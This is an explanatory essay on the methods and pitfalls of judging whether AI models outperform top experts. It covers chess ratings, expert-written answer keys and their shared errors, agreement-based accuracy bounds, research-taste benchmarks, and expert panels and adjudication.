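# Judging whether an AI model surpasses top experts when experts are the only evaluators

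## What it takes to show that a model is better than the best experts

Evaluating an AI model usually means comparing its output with something people already trust, such as a labelled answer or a specialist's work. This worked well when models were plainly weaker than specialists, because a specialist could see what was wrong with an answer. Models now work in medicine, law and scientific research at a level where specialists may no longer be able to do this. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know whether a model has surpassed the best people in a field, but often the only people able to judge are those it may have surpassed.

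### Why games and proofs settle the question

In chess, game results show which player is stronger, so nobody has to understand or judge the moves. The Elo system turns results into ratings, on the assumption that a player rated d points above an opponent will score, on average, a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. Chessdom's *New record* reports that the chess engine Stockfish scored 61 percent over 260 games against opponents with an average rating of 3625. Under the formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 78 points and a rating near 3703, close to the 3707 Stockfish had on the rating list.

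Ratings also show when machines passed people. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the match did not establish that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Those ratings come from separate lists, so a gap of 51 points is weak evidence that the engine was stronger. By July 2020 the top engine was rated 3558, high enough that the use of separate lists hardly mattered.

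Go provides a case in which both expert opinion and the result are on record. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developer's own account, calls move 37 of the second game pivotal. But in *What was so great about Move 37*, a forum discussion, a viewer of the live broadcast recalls that the professional commentator placed the stone on his board and then moved it because he thought it was an input error. In the same discussion, the main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, writes that modern engines evaluate the position almost the same before and after the move, and that other moves were about as good. Experts probably misjudged the move both times, first as a blunder and then as a stroke of genius, but the match result did not depend on their opinion.

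In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so experts don't have to judge whether the proof is correct. A model that proves a statement mathematicians had tried and failed to prove has done something they could not do. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

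Most professional work has neither kind of referee. Chip Huyen remarks in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that the result of a chess game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move. Judging a contract clause, a treatment plan or a choice of next experiment is much more like judging a single move.

### Chess engines graded by grandmasters

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines that chess had relied on expert grading, as these other fields do. In 1970, an early program called Mac Hack VI wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. To track progress, grandmasters grade moves, and an engine does well if it finds the best move in a position or at least avoids blunders. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, with rankings close to the engines' real strength. It would have started to fail in the late 1990s, because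 the moves grandmasters play are not always the ones that win. Ten years later, when all the engines were better than the best humans, the grades would have been meaningless.

The engine and the grandmaster get the same mark wherever they choose the same move, so only the positions where they choose different moves, the contested items, can show which is the better player. A weak engine differs from the grandmaster mostly by mistake, so marking it down for this is fair. A very strong engine differs mostly where the grandmaster has missed something, but it is marked down in the same way, so past some level of strength an engine's score falls as it improves.

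Real grandmasters would often have accepted the engine's move after an afternoon studying it and the position. But losing is much of what persuades a chess player, and the thought experiment excludes games.

Manheim's medical cases lack the clear wins and losses that games provide. Suppose a model reports cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see any. Judged against the radiologists' labels, that is a false alarm and lowers the model's score. If the patient has a visible tumour a year later, someone could correct the record, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. It is even harder to show that a model is right about treatment. If it recommends a drug that doctors believe to be harmful in that condition, and they decline to prescribe it, there will be no patient outcome that could prove the model right.

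Both are cases of hidden superiority, where the model is better than the experts but the evaluation does not show it. A test that is too easy has the same effect, because when the best humans and the best models all get full marks, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get the same score. Manheim makes a related point about self-driving cars. Accident counts are a real outcome, but the cars keep to the speed limit, so the counts don't show whether the cars would stay safer than people at much higher speeds.

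The opposite error is false superiority, where an evaluation makes a model look better than the experts when it is not. This can happen when the experts were rushed, the test questions were in the model's training data, or the judges favored fluent prose.

### Three jobs that experts do

Some experts produce the work that the model's work is compared with. They need to be well prepared, because a badly prepared rival makes any model look good. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, with equal computing budgets, equal time and the same coding model.

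Other experts write the answer key used to score a model. In Huyen's example of fraud detection, analysts label a batch of transactions once so that they don't have to review every prediction. The key stands in for the true answer, meaning the one that is correct or best, whether or not anyone can observe it. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, object to how easily this substitution happens. Games have an objective score, but in classification tasks researchers treat human labels as the truth, which implicitly assumes that the labellers are better than any model trained on their labels. When the key contains an error, a model that gets the item right loses points, and a model that has learned the same error gains them.

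Experts can also judge finished work without an answer key. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers from AI tools head to head without knowing which tool had written each one. The result depends entirely on the specialists' ability to recognise the better answer on the spot.

Even when different experts compete against the model, write the answer key and judge the answers, they can all make the same mistake because they went to the same schools and read the same textbooks. Recruiting more experts does not remove such a shared error.

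### Better than which experts?

Published proposals differ widely on the comparator, the human standard that a model is said to surpass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) suggests a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits claims about people in general but not claims about experts such as surgeons. A stricter, well-known scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), puts "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "virtuoso" at the 99th, and reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone.

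The choice of comparison group can greatly change a result. The first reports on GPT-4's bar exam performance placed it at the 90th percentile. Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing describes a re-examination that placed it at the 69th percentile of all candidates and at the 48th among those who passed, the only candidates who went on to become lawyers.

Three comparisons matter for claims about top experts: with the average expert, with the best expert, and with a panel working together. Suppose three lawyers answer ten yes-or-no questions with known answers and score 9, 7 and 5, while a model scores 8. The panel's answer to each question is the majority vote.

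| | Lawyers err on different questions | Lawyers err on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average lawyer | 7 | 7 |
| Best lawyer | 9 | 9 |
| Panel of three | 10 | 7 |
| Model | 8 | 8 |

In the left-hand column, no two lawyers get the same question wrong, so the majority is always right. The model beats the average lawyer but loses to the best one and to the panel. In the right-hand column, all the individual scores are the same, but the best lawyer's one mistake and the middle lawyer's three are all on the five questions that the weakest lawyer gets wrong. The majority is now wrong three times, so the model beats the panel but still loses to the best lawyer.

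Anyone who claims that a model "outperforms experts" needs to specify which human standard it was compared with. The statistical certificate from Xu and colleagues covers only the average annotator, defined as one picked at random. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task, which is a harder standard than any one participant's record because different people can supply the best attempt on different tasks. That attempt is still only the best of a handful, and someone better may not have taken part.

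### Reliability and validity

Without true answers, evaluators tend to rely on agreement. A judgment is reliable if different judges, or the same judge on another day, reach the same verdict, and it is valid if the verdict is right. Unreliability is a bad sign, because a judge who prefers one of two memos on Monday and the other on Thursday has been wrong at least once. Reliability is much weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because two annotators who always make the same mistake also agree perfectly.

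*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) faces this problem with language models that grade an AI dental hygiene coach. Its screening stages can compare candidate judges with one another but cannot show that any of them is correct. The paper proposes using a human expert to address this, but warns that the expert may not be completely right either.

The clinical study has a similar gap. Three language models repeated the specialists' blind comparisons, and their rankings had average correlations with the specialists' of −0.20, 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations measure only agreement, so they can't show whether the models or the specialists were in error. Most likely the models judged badly, and the one with the lowest correlation markedly favoured its own answers.

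### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists were comparing trained people with simple statistical rules long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the rule did as well or better in every one. The oldest comparison they describe dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. In a later tally of 136 studies, the formula did better in 64, the clinicians did better in 8, and the rest were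 about level, even though the clinicians usually had more information.

Researchers could make these comparisons because the outcomes eventually became known. A parolee violates parole or does not, and a student's grades arrive at the end of the year. In one early study of electroshock therapy, the outcome measure was less independent of the forecasters. The psychiatric staff made the forecasts, and a meeting of therapy staff later rated how the patients had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that these ratings made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were, but the formula still did better.

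Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether one could improve on experts without using outcomes. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients, each with a firm diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient after seeing only a profile of 11 personality test scores. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the equation's predictions with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist.

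The explanation is a piece of algebra. Write V for validity, here the correlation with the diagnoses:

$$V_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + N\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad V_{\text{copy}} = G R_e$$

R_e measures how well a linear equation on the test scores can predict the diagnoses, and R_s measures how well one can predict the judge's ratings. G is the match between those two equations, and N is whatever the judge gets right beyond them. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, R_e .46, R_s .77 and N .08. The copy loses the small nonlinear insight in N, but it also removes the factor R_s, which includes the judge's day-to-day inconsistency. Removing R_s raised accuracy more than losing N lowered it.

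| Goldberg's comparison | Validity |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Linear copy of the typical psychologist | .31 |
| Panel (average of all 29) | .35 |
| Best psychologist | .39 |
| Simple formula on five test scores | .44 |

The formula beat all three comparators. Averaging 29 people removed most of their individual inconsistency, but the panel still reached only .35, so the remaining gap to the formula must be mostly error the judges shared. The best psychologist outperformed the panel, but Goldberg could identify that person only because he had the diagnoses. Neither a judge's consistency nor closeness to the group average was a reliable guide to accuracy. However, clinicians had also made the diagnoses, so these are closer to an answer key written by experts than to an observed outcome such as a parole violation.

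In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Benjamin Recht (2025) writes that findings of this kind apply when the problem has few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and predictions are judged only on average.

### From chess players to legal advice

Chess meets such conditions easily, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) could show in *Transcendence* that a model had surpassed the players it learned from. They trained small neural networks on written records of lichess.org games, without showing them a board or the rules. Each network learned only from players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. It then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose ratings the researchers had calibrated beforehand. The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The network limited to 1500 did not surpass that rating, probably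 because stronger players' moves vary less.

The gain comes from a kind of voting. A network that imitates many players learns the average of their choices, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, sampling from that average can never beat the best of them. If the network picks its most likely move nearly every time, one player's blunder is outvoted by the others. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised. The "experts" were amateurs, so beating the best of them falls far short of beating the best humans.

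Formally, a model transcends its teachers if its average reward is higher than the best teacher's. This requires a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional world with invented facts, so answers can be scored. A model trained on 100 simulated experts, each right about a fifth of those facts, answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. The simulated experts made independent mistakes, but Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, which voting does not correct.

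Suppose a company trains a model on the memos of a thousand lawyers and announces that it gives better legal advice than any of them. Lawyers have no skill ratings, so nobody could have limited the training data to a known level of skill, and the model can't be tested 300 times against an opponent of known strength. A client asks once and follows one piece of advice, and the outcome also depends on the facts, the other side and the court. The advice the client rejected produces no outcome to compare. "Better" may also mean more than one thing. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified*, a forum post, imagines a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate five dollars but worse than a human at getting them into rehab, and legal advice has at least as many aspects as persuasion.

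Some of a lawyer's judgments, such as a prediction of how a court will rule, can be checked against what happens, as in a forecasting contest. But for the memo itself, the closest thing to a reward function is what other lawyers think of it, or what they would have written instead.

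## Scoring a model against answers written by experts

The most common way to score a model is to compare its answers with those written by experts, because a computer can mark any number of models against a single answer key. This works for medical exam questions, contract clauses that lawyers have sorted into enforceable and unenforceable, and scans that radiologists have read. Often another expert takes the same test, so that the model's score can be compared with a human's. A small part of the test determines whether the difference between those two scores is meaningful.

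### The gap comes from the contested items

Take a test on which every item has two possible answers, one of them true. As with the grandmasters' grades for chess engines, only the contested items can produce a gap between a model's score and an expert's. Call their share of the test d, and let c, the true share, be the fraction of them on which the model is right. On the remaining fraction, 1 − c, the expert is right. The model's true lead is therefore

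$$\text{true gap} = dc - d(1-c) = d(2c-1)$$

The key contains mistakes too. Let r, the judge accuracy, be the probability that the key has the right answer on a contested item. The model earns a mark when it and the key are both right, and also when both are wrong, which happens on a fraction cr + (1 − c)(1 − r) of the contested items. The expert earns the mark on the rest. Subtracting one from the other gives

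$$\text{measured gap} = d(2c-1)(2r-1)$$

So errors in the key multiply the true gap by 2r − 1. A perfect key leaves the gap unchanged, and a key with r = 0.75 halves it. At r = 0.5 the model and the expert tie, however different they are. Below 0.5 the ranking reverses, so a model that is better than the expert scores lower. The same algebra holds when a judge picks the better of two pieces of work. With more than two options, the model and the expert can both be wrong on a contested item, which complicates the formula, but the items on which they agree still cancel out.

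Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the model is right on 70 of the 100 contested ones. The expert is right on the other 30, so the model's true lead is 4 percentage points. Under a key with r = 0.8, the model gets credit for 56 of the 70 items it has right and 6 of the 30 it has wrong. Its score on the contested items is then 62 to the expert's 38, a measured lead of 2.4 points on the whole test.

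Random errors like these make the result less precise, but a longer test makes up for them. With about three times as many items, this answer key would distinguish the model from the expert as reliably as a perfect key does on the original test.

### A key that repeats the expert's mistakes

That calculation used one value of r for all contested items, which assumes that the key's errors are independent of the expert's. But experts share errors, so the key is most likely to be wrong where the expert who takes the test is wrong. Suppose the key is right on 90 percent of the contested items where the expert is right, but on only 40 percent of those where the model is right. The model then gets 28 marks for correct answers and 3 for incorrect ones, and the expert gets the other 69.

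To calculate the scores a reader would see, suppose also that the model and the expert are both right on 860 of the 900 uncontested items, and that the key has no errors on those 900.

| Scored against | Model | Expert | Model's lead | Accuracy of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 93.0 | 89.0 | +4.0 | 100 |
| Key with random errors (r = 0.8) | 92.2 | 89.8 | +2.4 | 98.0 |
| Key that shares the expert's errors | 89.1 | 92.9 | −3.8 | 95.5 |

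The key shares errors with the expert, and this has almost exactly swapped the two scores, even though the key is right on 955 of the 1,000 items. Someone who audited 100 items at random would find four or five mistakes and would probably be satisfied. An audit of the contested items would find 45 mistakes in 100, and the model is right on 42 of those 45. Correcting a key therefore does the most good on contested items.

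This key is right on most of the contested items, 55 out of 100. With r = 0.55, the formula predicts a 0.4-point lead for the model. The prediction fails because the key's mistakes fall mostly on items where the expert is wrong. If the key stays at 90 percent where the expert is right, it has to be right on more than 67 percent of the items where the expert is wrong before the model comes out ahead. A longer test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

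In the extreme case, where an expert's own answers serve as the answer key, the expert scores 100 percent by construction and a model can at best tie. Likewise, when a panel's majority vote serves as the key, no score against it, taken at face value, can put a model above the panel.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Nobody knows c or r outside invented examples. Xu and colleagues' method uses only the labels to find an upper bound on the human annotators' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the humans' upper bound, the model is more accurate.

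The ceiling comes from a simple fact. Two people who are both right about an item must agree on it, so they cannot both be right more often than they agree. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator's being right makes another at least as likely to be right as usual, which is plausible because some items are easier than others. Under that assumption, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their two accuracies, and so that product cannot exceed their rate of agreement. Averaging over all pairs of K annotators, with ℓᵢ for the label that annotator i gives, yields

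$$\text{average accuracy} \;\le\; U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

If annotators agree 81 percent of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 90 percent. It may be far lower, because they may agree on wrong answers.

The sum also pairs each annotator with themselves, and these self-pairs always agree. With three annotators, they make up three of the nine pairs, which raises U noticeably. Xu and colleagues therefore also compute a version without self-pairs, which was closer to the truth in their tests. This version is still only an approximate ceiling. If two annotators are right on 100 and 50 percent of two-option items, they average 75 percent. But they agree on only half the items, so the estimated ceiling is the square root of 0.5, or about 71 percent, which is below their actual average.

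The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its ordinary benchmark score, meaning how often it agrees with the majority vote or some other combination of the human labels. This score differs from the model's true accuracy only because of items where the combined label is wrong. On those items, the model loses marks for true answers and gains marks for repeating the error. The score does not overstate the model's accuracy as long as the losses are at least as large as the gains. The method therefore also assumes that, on these items, the model gives the true answer more often than it gives any particular wrong one. With two options, the model would have to be right on more than half of them.

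Certifying a model then takes four steps. The tester computes the ceiling U for the annotators, computes the floor L for the model, checks that L is larger, and works out how likely it is that the difference is more than luck in the choice of items. For the last step, the tester divides the margin between two allowances for sampling error, t_u for the annotators and t_l for the model, so that they just use it up. With N items the confidence is at least

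$$S = 1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2}, \qquad \text{where } L - t_l = \sqrt{U^2 + t_u}$$

### Counting shapes, then reading sentences

Xu and colleagues first tried this on two tasks with known answers. For each task, a program drew 100 pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and counted the objects in them. Ten workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then judged each picture. In one task they said which of three colours was the most common, and in the other, which of five shapes.

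The average worker was right on 83.6 percent of the colour pictures, and on 85.0 percent of those that another worker got right. For shapes the figures were 54.2 and 58.6 percent, so the assumption about annotators held in both tasks. The assumption about models held too. Xu and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks, one on 512 generated pictures and the other on 128. Both networks were right on all the colour pictures that the combined human label got wrong. On the shape pictures it got wrong, the stronger network was right 89.5 percent of the time and the weaker one 57.9 percent. The stronger network exceeded both versions of the ceiling once there were more than four annotators for colours, or more than six for shapes. The weaker network was only slightly better than people at colours, and the method was inconclusive there.

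That result supports the mathematics fairly well, but it offers less support for using the method on models trained on human labels. These networks learned to find objects in generated pictures and then counted them, so they had no obvious way to learn the workers' miscounts.

The real tasks came from two standard collections of English sentences. The task in the first is to classify a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative, using either two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5). The task in the second, SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

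| | SST-5 | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 2,210 | 1,821 | 10,000 |
| Annotators per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ceiling for the average annotator, with self-pairs | 0.790 | 0.960 | 0.904 |
| Ceiling without self-pairs | 0.660 | 0.939 | 0.879 |
| Floor for the best model | 0.591 | 0.971 | 0.919 |
| Confidence that the model is better | – | 0.62 | 0.9999 |

No model came near either ceiling on five-class sentiment. On the other two tasks, the best model exceeded both ceilings, but the confidence is much higher for SNLI, mainly because it has more than five times as many items as SST-2. Another model, BERT-large, exceeded the lower SST-2 ceiling by one point, but the formula gave zero confidence for that result.

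The confidence figures should be discounted further, because Xu and colleagues computed them with the lower, approximate ceilings (0.939 for SST-2 and 0.879 for SNLI). With the higher ceiling of 0.904, the confidence for SNLI drops from 0.9999 to about 0.7. With the higher ceiling of 0.960 for SST-2, the formula gives a negative number however the margin is divided, so there is no guarantee. The SNLI result is fairly good evidence if the assumptions hold, but the SST-2 result is weak evidence at best.

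### Average annotators and shared errors

Even a confidence of 0.9999 would not show that a model beats the best annotator, because the ceiling applies to the annotators' average accuracy. Like the model that competed with the three lawyers, a certified model may still lose to the best person. This hardly matters in crowd work, where nobody hires the single best labeller of sentences, but in surgery or appellate law the best person may be the one a client wants to compare with the model.

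The assumption about models is the weaker part of the method. A model trained on human labels can learn the mistakes that many labellers share. When the key contains one of those mistakes, the model may repeat it instead of giving the true answer. Its agreement with the key then overstates its accuracy, and the supposed floor is too high.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose a large panel answers 1,000 two-option items. Everyone is right on 900 of them. The other 100 are misleading, and each annotator independently gets each one wrong with probability 0.7, so the majority is wrong on practically all 100. The average annotator is right on 930 items. Two annotators agree on all 900 easy items and on about 58 of the misleading ones (49 where both are wrong and 9 where both are right). Their agreement rate is therefore 95.8 percent, which puts the ceiling at 97.9 percent.

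| | True accuracy | Agreement with the key | Above the ceiling of 97.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 93.0 | | |
| Model that has learned the majority's answers | 90.0 | 100.0 | Yes |
| Model that is always right | 100.0 | 90.0 | No |

The model that copies the majority passes even though it is worse than the average annotator, and with enough items the formula would give it nearly complete confidence. The same shared mistake causes both this false superiority and the hidden superiority of the perfect model, which fails in the next row.

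The assumption about annotators holds throughout this example, so checking it alone offers no protection. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible to test both assumptions. This is usually feasible for sentences or pictures, but in a field where experts are the only source of answers, it requires already having the true answers that the method was meant to do without.

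### Research proposals and ten researchers' taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI models on a task much closer to professional judgment than labelling a sentence as positive or negative, which does not take an expert. The models judge pairs of proposals for research on AI safety, meaning the prevention of harm from AI systems, and are scored by their agreement with experienced researchers. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so there were no results to check the judgments against.

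Baig and colleagues, who worked at or with the AI company Anthropic, had its model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them looked at each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could then revise their scores.

The researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. An analysis of 129 disagreements suggests why. In 17 percent of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In 23 percent, the two made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, or combined them differently. Misreadings are errors, and experiments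 could settle many of the differences in prediction, but there may be no correct way to weight the criteria.

To get a usable key, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, which raised agreement to 68 percent. They also required the scores to differ by at least two points and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the key an estimated 77 percent of the time. Because these rules favour preferences that several people hold firmly, they remove a lot of noise but would keep any conviction that the researchers wrongly share.

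Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 60 percent of the labels, the most of the 19 models in the study. The others matched between 41 and 59 percent. With 92 pairs, random guessing would match between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of the range expected from chance and the other models' scores are within it.

### Could a near-chance model be the better judge?

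A near-chance score shows that a model cannot stand in for these researchers as a reviewer, and predicting their feedback was one of the uses Baig and colleagues had in mind. The score does not show whether the model's judgment is worse than the researchers'.

If each pair has one better proposal, the model and the key must agree whenever both are right. The ceiling for annotators follows from the same fact. Suppose the model is right on a share m of the pairs and the key on a share a. Both are right on at least m + a − 1 of the pairs, so the match rate s must be at least that high. The model can therefore be more accurate than the key only if a is less than (1 + s)/2. This means the key must be wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs if the match rate is 50 percent, and on more than a fifth if it is 60 percent. A model with perfect judgment would score exactly a, so it would score at chance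 only if half the labels were wrong.

How much the researchers' agreement of 77 percent supports their labels depends on whether they made the same errors. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 87 percent of the time, and a model scoring near chance would have to be a worse judge than they are. If they shared errors, the answer key could be much less accurate at the same level of agreement. Some shared taste is likely, because all ten came from two AI safety organisations and worked from the same written criteria. Shared errors on a quarter of the pairs would be a lot, but the data don't rule that out.

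There are other reasons to doubt the answer key. One researcher supplied about 40 percent of the labels. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' score comparisons contradicted the label, but models that agreed with those comparisons were still marked wrong. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes to read each proposal and another four to discuss it. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

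The headline scores also leave out the models' own opinions, because the instructions told each model to set its taste aside and predict what a particular researcher had preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 46. With so few pairs, these changes may be noise. The second set of scores is still the better place to start looking for hidden superiority, because a model can fail to guess a researcher's preference without disagreeing with it.

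The models' own behaviour is stronger evidence against them. Reversing the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points on average. These shifts can't reflect merits that the researchers missed, because the proposals themselves didn't change. The models that order affected most also tended to have lower scores.

Baig and colleagues also found that, on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same research question, many models dwelt on how well each proposal answered it. The written criteria, which the models were also given, told the researchers not to do this. Fable 5 matched 31 percent of the labels on those pairs when shown the question and 47 percent when it was hidden. Hiding it raised the match rates of five leading models by 17 points on average. This bias was a mistake under the test's rules, though one could argue that a good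 proposal should answer the question.

That bias matters when interpreting the lowest scores. Seven of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested matched fewer than half of the labels, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41 percent. A model whose choices were unrelated to the labels would score about 50 percent, so a score reliably below that would mean that the model was detecting something the researchers cared about and choosing the opposite way. Superior insight is one possible cause, as with the chess engine that grandmasters mark down more as it improves, but there are others. On the 18 same-question pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 22 percent of the labels when it saw the question and 56 percent when it didn't, so the likely cause there is the bias toward answering the question. With only 92 pairs in the test, luck alone could also explain a score of 41 percent.

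Still, a related result makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that models surpass experts without the scores showing it. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, scored participants on eight research problems by how good a result they reached for the computing they used. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So a model can beat experienced researchers at deciding what to try next, even though other models did little better than chance that year at matching researchers' opinions of proposals.

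The two tests do not contradict each other. *TasteVal* gave every participant a fixed problem, while judging a proposal depends largely on deciding whether its problem is worth working on. A model could be excellent when the problem is fixed but poor at deciding which problems are worthwhile. Present evidence makes this the likelier explanation for most of these models, since the order of the proposals easily swayed some of them. Finding out who was right about a particular pair would require carrying out both proposals.

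## Expert panels and answer keys that are corrected

Nobody will carry out every disputed research proposal, so people who build answer keys try to improve the keys. They can consult more experts or better ones, and recheck an answer when a model's response contradicts it.

### Voting

A majority vote is the simplest way to turn several opinions into one answer. Suppose five experts each get 80 percent of two-option items right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, so its accuracy is

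$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

Now suppose all the experts make the same mistake on 10 percent of the items, while their other mistakes remain independent. Each of them still gets 80 percent right overall.

| Experts on the panel | Accuracy with independent mistakes | Accuracy with a shared mistake on 10 percent of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
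| 3 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 89.0 |
| 9 | 98.0 | 89.9 |

Adding more experts never raises the last column above 90. The experts who share mistakes also agree with each other more often, 82 percent of the time compared with 68 percent, so their panel looks more reliable even though it is worse.

### Discussion until everyone agrees

An expert who notices something the others missed will be outvoted, but may persuade them if they discuss the case. In adjudication, experts first answer alone and then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared adjudication with voting. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, and then reviewed every image on which they disagreed.

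After discussion, the specialists graded 210 images as moderate or worse. Working alone, each had identified between 74 and 82 percent of these, and their majority grade had been moderate or worse for 88 percent. The other 25 reached that level only after discussion. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 images, and 97 of the new grades were more severe. Most of the eyes were healthy, so random errors would mostly have made the first grades too severe. Since the corrections mostly made the grades more severe, the specialists probably shared a tendency to overlook faint signs of disease when working alone.

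Krause and colleagues also scored three versions of a grading model against both keys. Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a random image with moderate or worse disease above a random image without it.

| Key | Earlier model | Same model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The final model improved on the earlier one by 0.034 under the majority key and by 0.044 under the adjudicated key, so the majority key understated the improvement by almost a quarter.

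The adjudicated grades are still not the true answers, because nobody followed the patients to see what happened to their eyes. The specialists also clarified some definitions during their discussions, so some grades changed because the definitions did. If all three specialists missed the same lesion, they had no disagreement about it to discuss.

The rule for settling a dispute can matter as much as who the reviewers are. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very hard questions from specialists in many fields, reports a review of its biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers in a process that included several reviewers and a reply from the question's author. The figure would have been 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

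### Giving better experts more weight

Counting every vote equally underuses the best expert's knowledge. If mistakes are independent and an expert is right on two-option items with probability p, the most accurate rule weights that expert's vote by log(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 95 percent of the time then outvotes three colleagues who are each right 70 percent of the time, but not four. Weighting can therefore produce the right answer to an item that most of the panel gets wrong, but not to one that everybody gets wrong.

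The difficulty is estimating p. Roger Cooke's method for combining experts' numerical estimates uses calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. It gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examine 49 such studies and point out that ignoring past performance amounts to assuming that differences between experts are just luck. On calibration questions not used to set the weights, though, performance-weighted panels tend to be more informative than equally weighted ones but less statistically accurate.

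Forecasters build up a track record as events unfold, but a lawyer who advises on contract drafting may never get one.

### Choosing experts without known answers

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index of expertise that needs no answer key. It asks for two things that any good judge must do, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly when the same case comes round again:

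$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{discrimination between cases}}{\text{inconsistency on repeated cases}}$$

When a judge rates cases on a numerical scale, inconsistency is the average variance among ratings of the same case. Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average ratings for each case, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each case. Suppose four doctors each rate the risk of three patients twice, and the true risks are 20, 50 and 80.

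| Doctor | Patient at 20 | Patient at 50 | Patient at 80 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and steady | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |
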